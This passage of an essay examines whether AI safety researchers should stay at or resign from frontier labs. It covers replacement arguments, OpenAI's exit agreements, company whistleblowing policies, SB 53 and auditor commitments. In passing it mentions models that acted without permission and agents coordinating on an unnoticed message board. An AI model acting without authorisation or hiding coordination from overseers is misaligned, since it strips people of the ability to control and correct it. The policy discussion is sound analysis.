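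Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it may well fail and that people should also prepare for Plan C. Under Plan C, the race continues until AI is close to superintelligence. The companies that take alignment seriously then pause together for as long as they are ahead of the companies that don't, perhaps two months or six. They use that time to study alignment with the help of their advanced models, and release a superintelligence just before the others catch up. The plan requires that careful companies are in the lead, use it as promised, and still have good alignment teams by then. If the best safety researchers have all quit, the company may waste the pause.

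In an invented example, a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and things go well 90% of the time with a pause and 40% of the time without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then (.10 × .90) + (.90 × .40) = 45%. If a wave of resignations weakened the alignment teams and lowered the 40% to 35%, the publicity would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to about 18% to make up for it. If the publicity raised the chance of a pause only to 11%, the overall chance of a good outcome would fall to about 41%.

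Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed with what he considered Alexander's best point, that a pause probably won't happen and many of the good outcomes would come from Plan C. But he doubted that a moderate campaign for resignations would hurt Plan C at all. By his reasoning, the 40% in the example would not fall, so even a small rise in the chance of a pause would be worth having. He also thought it obvious that resignations raise the alarm, and argued that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

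Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the principle behind Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*, though he claims only medium confidence. He points out that Plan C and openly nationalist plans to win the AI race rest on the same reasoning, that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good side, so we should build it first. He asks what happens if everyone reasons this way. The rule "race if you are the good side" cannot distinguish the good side from the others, because nearly everyone believes they are on it. Buterin borrowed this test from Alexander himself, who had argued in the 2010s for methods, such as honest debate, that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong.

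Buterin's objection is stronger against a company's decision to race than against a researcher's decision to stay on its safety team. If safety researchers at every company, including the reckless ones, stayed and did their jobs well, the world would probably be safer than if they all left and the race continued. Capabilities researchers who all did the same would speed up the race. Alexander was attacking the demand that both groups leave, and Bengio's appeal covers both, but the right choice may differ between them.

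### If someone else took the job

One of the most common reasons for staying is that someone worse would take the researcher's place. According to Benton, many safety researchers feel caught between being replaced by less conscientious people if they stop and possibly taking part in enormous harm if they continue. The argument for staying depends on quantities that a researcher can at least write down.

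Suppose a safety researcher thinks her work inside the company is worth 10 units, where one unit is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. If she left, the company would hire someone whose work was worth 6. By staying, she also speeds up the race a little more than that person would, which subtracts 1 unit. An outside evaluator has offered her a job where she would add 2, after allowing for whoever else might take it. Staying is worth 10 − 6 − 1 = 3, which is more than 2, so she should stay. The table changes one assumption at a time.

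| Assumption | Her effect inside | Replacement's effect | Extra speeding of the race | Value of staying | Value of the outside job | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay |
| The replacement is careless | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | Stay |
| The replacement is nearly as good | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Leave |
| She overrated her own work | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Leave |
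| Her work speeds up releases | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Leave |
| The evaluator has better access | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Leave |

Changing any of the assumptions can reverse the answer, but some need to change much less than others. The two choices become equal if her own effect is 10% smaller than she thinks, or if her replacement's is a sixth larger. By contrast, the outside job would have to be worth 50% more, or the acceleration of the race would have to double. Her decision therefore depends most on the difference between her effect and her replacement's. Both are large, nobody can measure either, and the first is her own judgment of how much she matters. Even a small bias of the kind Bengio and Zarkesh describe could keep her in the wrong job.

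The replacement argument has to apply to both the harm and the good a researcher does. If she says that she isn't responsible for speeding up a model because the company would build it without her, she must accept that the company might also run many of the same safety tests without her. To avoid that conclusion, she has to show that her replacement would be worse at safety in particular. This is plausible for someone with rare skills or the trust of senior managers, but less so for a recent recruit at a company with many qualified applicants.

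The calculation would be different for Coxon, because a pretraining researcher does little directly for safety and has most of his effect by speeding up his company. He might count that as a benefit if he thought the company was much more careful than its rivals, as the Anthropic researcher on LessWrong did. If he came to think it was only slightly more careful, as Zarkesh did, he would have little reason to stay. But if the company could easily replace him, his departure would hardly slow it down, and most of the good he did by leaving would come from what he said.

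Publicity is hard to include in the calculation because a few resignations get nearly all of it. Suppose that one public resignation in 100 changes the debate and is worth 200 units, while the other 99 are worth nothing. The average is 2 units, enough to make the researcher in the starting case leave, although she would almost certainly achieve nothing by leaving. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that similar warnings had reached few outsiders for years, and that the Hugging Face break-in and AI's scientific breakthroughs had made the public more willing to listen. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, add that company chief executives kept attention high by calling for a slowdown themselves. A similar letter posted six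 months earlier or later might have had much less effect.

The calculation also treats each decision separately. A company can replace one researcher, but it might not be able to replace 50 who left together. It would then have to slow down or go ahead with much weaker safety work, and nobody can be sure which it would choose. The critic on LessWrong thought a mass resignation would shock politicians into action. The DeepMind researcher doubted it, because many other employees work on getting models to follow instructions, and a company could present them to politicians as its alignment team.

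### People missing from the record

Those who explain their choice in public are a small and unusual group. Employees who quit quietly, out of loyalty to colleagues or because of a contract, leave no letter, and those who are content seldom write essays about it. Zarkesh says not many people leave Anthropic. This could mean that most of its staff are satisfied, that they don't want to lose their shares, or that they feel the "fatalism" Coxon described to *Time*, accepting the race and trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

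Effects on company decisions are even harder to see. If a safety researcher persuades her managers to delay a model for a month, outsiders see the release but not the delay. When a change becomes public, it usually has several possible causes. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to their employees' concerns, but both were also investigating incidents in which their models had acted without permission. OpenAI had meanwhile begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Supporters of staying could cite the pauses as a success for employees who raise concerns internally, while critics could cite the new model as evidence that those employees changed very little.

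The DeepMind researcher's best evidence for staying would be a list of decisions he had changed, but he probably could not publish it without breaching confidentiality, so his critics cannot check how much influence he has had. A company could help by letting an outside evaluator read the records of its last 20 or so release decisions and publish how often an objection from safety staff changed the outcome. If the number were close to zero, researchers would have a much weaker reason to stay. A high number would support the DeepMind researcher's claim that insiders can make a difference, though their replacements might have made the same objections.

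## Contracts, shares, company policies and whistleblower law

Until May 2024, researchers leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI withdrew the threat after journalists published the documents containing it. The company has since issued a detailed policy on raising concerns, and California has passed a law that protects some AI employees who report dangers. Speaking out is therefore less risky than it was. But a researcher can still lose her job and the shares she has yet to earn, and American law gives her little protection if she talks to anyone except her employer or the government.

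### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company publicly. OpenAI's version lasted for life, and a former employee could breach it just by admitting it existed, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

Staff had a strong reason to sign. In its termination letter, OpenAI told people with vested units, meaning shares they already owned, to sign a release "within 60 days in order to retain such Units", according to Vox, as quoted by the blogger Hasnain. The release included the promise not to criticise the company. Some people had only a week to decide, Gizmodo reported. Technology workers often accept lower salaries in return for shares, so losing vested shares is rather like handing back past wages. A California employment lawyer called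 the threat "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the shares he stood to lose at nearly $2 million, and *OpenAI Exodus* puts them at 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI, but a confidentiality agreement still barred him from revealing its secrets.

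Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published company documents containing such clauses that Altman had signed, one of them dated April 2023, and a termination letter signed by Kwon. Chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely, so Altman's signature does not prove that he knew. It is harder to believe that Kwon did not know, because the letter stated the condition plainly.

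OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel any vested units or enforce their promises not to criticise the company, so Kokotajlo did not lose his shares. It had never carried out its threat to cancel units, but this is only mildly reassuring because it had no need to when people signed.

Saunders (2024), a former member of the Superalignment team, told a Senate committee that he had resigned because he lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive. In a letter to Altman, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) worried that the agreements might be stopping staff from telling regulators things they had a legal right to report.

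### The Right to Warn letter

According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, Kokotajlo's refusal brought together the people who wrote an open letter that June. The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), had 13 signers, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees. All four who still worked there signed anonymously.

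The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements against criticism about risk, and no interference with a critic's vested shares
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
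- freedom to raise concerns with those bodies and the public, provided that staff protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

Companies have most reason to resist the request about confidential information, because the employee would decide whether the other processes had failed, and disclosure cannot be undone. The signers partly met this objection by accepting that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once their company had one, but they did not say who should judge whether a process was adequate.

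### What a departing employee keeps

Shares usually vest over several years, and often none vest until the employee has worked for a minimum period. Coxon left Anthropic shortly before completing that period. In 2026, OpenAI was preparing to list its shares on a stock exchange, which gave staff another reason to consider when to leave.

A hypothetical researcher joins a company with a grant of 4,800 shares worth $200 each. The shares vest at 100 a month over four years, but she gets none if she leaves in the first year. The last column shows what she would also have lost under a clause like OpenAI's old one if she had refused to sign.

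| She leaves after | Keeps | Forfeits by leaving | Extra loss under the old clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | $0 | $960,000 | $0 |
| 30 months | $600,000 | $360,000 | $600,000 |
| 48 months | $960,000 | $0 | $960,000 |

The longer a researcher serves, the less she loses by leaving, but under the old clause she would have lost more by refusing to sign. The clause therefore put the most pressure on long-serving employees, who probably knew the most.

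Without the clause, she can criticise the company after 30 months and keep $600,000. But even with no agreement about criticism, the company can make her lose the other $360,000 by dismissing her for criticising it while she still works there. She would lose the same amount by resigning.

A stock listing would eventually make it easier for her to sell her shares, but it gives her more reason to stay until then. Before a listing, she can usually sell only when the company arranges or permits a sale, so a critic could keep her shares and still have trouble selling them. The Right to Warn letter asked companies not to "hinder" vested benefits, which would cover this. After a listing, she could sell on the open market, normally after a waiting period of some months. If she expects the price to double, leaving after 30 months would cost her $720,000 in unvested shares.

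Her own criticism might lower the share price, but a 5% fall would take $30,000 off her vested shares, much less than she would lose if her job ended before the rest vested.

### Company policies on raising concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is 13 pages long. Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) summarises. Google DeepMind had published at most fragments of its policy by the turn of the year.

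| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks | No full policy published by January 2026 |
| Channels | Managers, compliance staff, HR, lawyers, security staff or a hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | Not public |
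| Anonymity | Yes, through the hotline, with replies | Yes, through an outside firm's reporting tool | Not public |
| Protection | Bans retaliation for reports in good faith | Bans retaliation for reports of such breaches | Not public |
| Contact with outsiders | Staff may go to government authorities without telling the company | The company says that it protects external reporting | Not public |

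Anthropic gave its statement about external reporting in its answers to a survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic's published policy seems to let outside evaluators use the reporting channel too, which is unusual. But the reports go to the executive responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy, who may not want to hear that the company is breaking it.

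OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two working days, investigate it and give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, compliance staff check whether "the right decision makers" had enough information, and may take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and promises only to tell the employee when it is over.

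The difference is reasonable because an investigator can establish whether someone faked an expense claim, but not whether a model is safe enough to release when experts disagree. The process should work well for a researcher whose warning never reached the people in charge, like the team that noticed the agents' message board, but it will do little for one whose managers heard her warning and released the model anyway.

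Executives can also ignore concerns even when employees have a channel for raising them. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

The "outside authorities" that OpenAI's staff may contact freely are regulators, police, Congress and other government bodies, not METR or journalists. The policy's examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels, so nine months before the October dismissals OpenAI had a written rule that could cover Signal chats. The policy did not specify what an employee assigned to work with an evaluator may tell the evaluator.

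AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company and judges that it fully or partly meets eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy gives employees no way to appeal and does not make its promise of protection legally binding. American employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a researcher whom OpenAI punished in breach of the policy might have no legal claim unless a statute protected her.

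AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before they report internally. It points out that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported inside their company. That figure shows little by itself, because most whistleblowers start inside. AIWI puts the share at 75% among successful SEC cases. If those cases were typical, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the others:

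(95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3

Successful cases are probably not typical, so the true ratio could be quite different. But confidential tips probably do lead to less retaliation, since an employer can hardly punish someone for a tip it never hears about.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the main American law written for AI employees. In the EU, a general whistleblower directive from 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, has not become law. The table draws on FindLaw's text of the California statute, the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, and Sayidali and colleagues' account of the federal bill.

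| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and others | AI employees, and contractors in a later version |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of EU law | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of law |
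| To whom | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | The company or the government |
| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees, with a burden of proof that favours the employee | The employer must show that it had another reason for the punishment | Remedies for retaliation, and no forced private arbitration |

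SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. This part of the law doesn't cover a researcher who thinks a model could kill 30 people. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it also doesn't cover a researcher who fears that criminals will direct a model to attack hospitals, however many patients might die.

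The law's other route may be more useful. California's general whistleblower law lets any employee report a suspected legal violation to the authorities, and SB 53 created new legal duties for AI companies. They must report critical safety incidents, and the largest must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. A researcher who knows that a published safety report is false can show an official the report and the test results that contradict it, without having to predict how many people might die. But the law does not protect her if she gives this evidence to METR or a newspaper instead.

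SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates, and send the reports to directors every quarter. An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. The Institute for Law & AI warns that someone could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim if the company retaliates.

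California's labour commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, less than 3% of what the invented researcher would forfeit if she lost her job after 30 months. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, although commentators disagree about what she could win. The institute expects she could get damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for not providing for compensatory or punitive damages.

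### The late changes to SB 53

Early drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor, board member or officer from retaliation for warning about risks. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, legislators limited this protection to employees with safety duties, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An expert panel appointed by the governor had recommended also covering contractors and other outsiders. The bill's supporters narrowed it to address opposition and also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

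Excluding contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. Most of a company's own safety researchers are probably covered, though the wording is vague enough that a court may have to decide.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that giving these protections to too many people would lead to more unfair use of them, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. That is a better argument against letting staff talk to the press than against letting a contractor write to the attorney general, because the attorney general does not compete with the companies.

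The statute requires only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, so a warning can qualify for protection even if no harm follows. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated the requirement when it reported that employees are protected only if harm has already occurred or they accurately predict a catastrophe. One campaigner also exaggerated in saying that employees would need "a crystal ball", but is right that the 50-person threshold could deter people, because a researcher worried about a new kind of accident can seldom estimate the number of victims.

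### Europe and Congress

The EU rules cover many more people than SB 53, but only when they report breaches of EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a researcher who thinks her employer has ignored such a risk may be able to report a breach.

European law also protects some disclosures to the public. According to OpenAI's appendix, an employee may go public if she has reported a concern and nobody took appropriate action in time, if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if she has reason to fear that an authority would expose her to retaliation or that someone would destroy the evidence. This resembles what the Right to Warn signers requested. The law may not help many of them, since most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety researchers work in California, and Google DeepMind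 is based in London, outside the EU.

In the United States, federal protection for whistleblowers depends largely on what they report. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, does not protect people from retaliation if they reported only inside their company. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected her.

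Grassley's bill, introduced in May 2025, would let such an employee report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken the law. Federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. The bill would protect the employee's job but would not require the government to accept her view of the risk. Companies could still face many reports about ordinary disputes over strategy, because AI researchers disagree about which dangers are substantial.

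In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment adding nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. As of early December, neither version appeared to have become law.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of a planned "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and that the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues, who support stronger whistleblower laws, do not claim to know who is right, but argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation discourages others from speaking up.

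A dismissal soon after an objection is weak evidence of retaliation when objecting is part of someone's job. If a safety executive raises a serious objection every eight weeks, and her employer dismisses her on a date unrelated to any of them, there is still a 50% chance that the dismissal falls within four weeks of her latest objection.

Both accounts could be partly true. A colleague may have made a sincere complaint, and executives who were tired of her objections may have been quicker to act on it. In such cases, SB 53 first requires the employee to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

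This rule would help an employee whose case was uncertain, but SB 53's protection for warnings about risk probably did not cover the executive, because her reported concerns were about children and sexual content, not weapons or a loss of control. She would need to rely on another law, for instance by showing that she had reasonable cause to believe the launch was illegal.

The most useful evidence would be the date of the discrimination complaint, whether the people who dismissed her knew of her objections, and how OpenAI treated other executives facing similar accusations. OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence. The company's case would be considerably stronger if the complaint was recorded before she objected. Its explanation would be much harder to believe if it had kept other executives after similar findings.

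### Outside auditors inside the company

Employees would need this protection less if someone else had the job of finding and reporting dangers. In September 2026, Altman promised to give evaluators access like an employee's, matching a promise Anthropic's Dario Amodei had made the same day. In the case of the redacted log, an evaluator embedded in the company could open the full version himself, so the researcher would not have to choose between her manager and her colleague.

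Companies can reasonably object that every additional person with such access is another possible source of leaks. The evaluator may also come to favour the company, especially after months among people he likes. The mock auditors in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment favoured their clients. Rotating evaluators between companies might reduce this bias, but each new evaluator would take time to learn the systems.

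The company can also end the arrangement. SB 53 does not protect evaluation organisations from retaliation, so one that reported a danger to the attorney general could lose its access and have no claim under that law. In September 2026, California passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors. These laws could help keep out unqualified firms, but certification alone does not protect a good evaluator from a client that dislikes its findings.

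### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that promised internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and independent committees to review the findings. In December, the companies agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

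The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and it sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, give it little to examine and still meet the deadline. Because companies hire their own auditors, they may also prefer ones who are unlikely to cause trouble. A regulator could choose the auditors instead, or the companies could pay into a common fund that assigned an auditor to each company.

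Supporters can fairly reply that companies can make voluntary promises sooner than legislators can pass laws. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that September. A public deadline also gives employees and journalists something specific to ask about in January.

The promise of an internal team adds least at companies that already have one. OpenAI has dissolved several, and the published deadlines would not stop a company from dissolving a team formed in December. The deadlines also do not protect team members who object to a release, give the team power to delay one, or guarantee it the independence that NASA gave its senior engineers. If the new teams report to the executives in charge of releases, their members will face the same conflict as the companies' current safety researchers.
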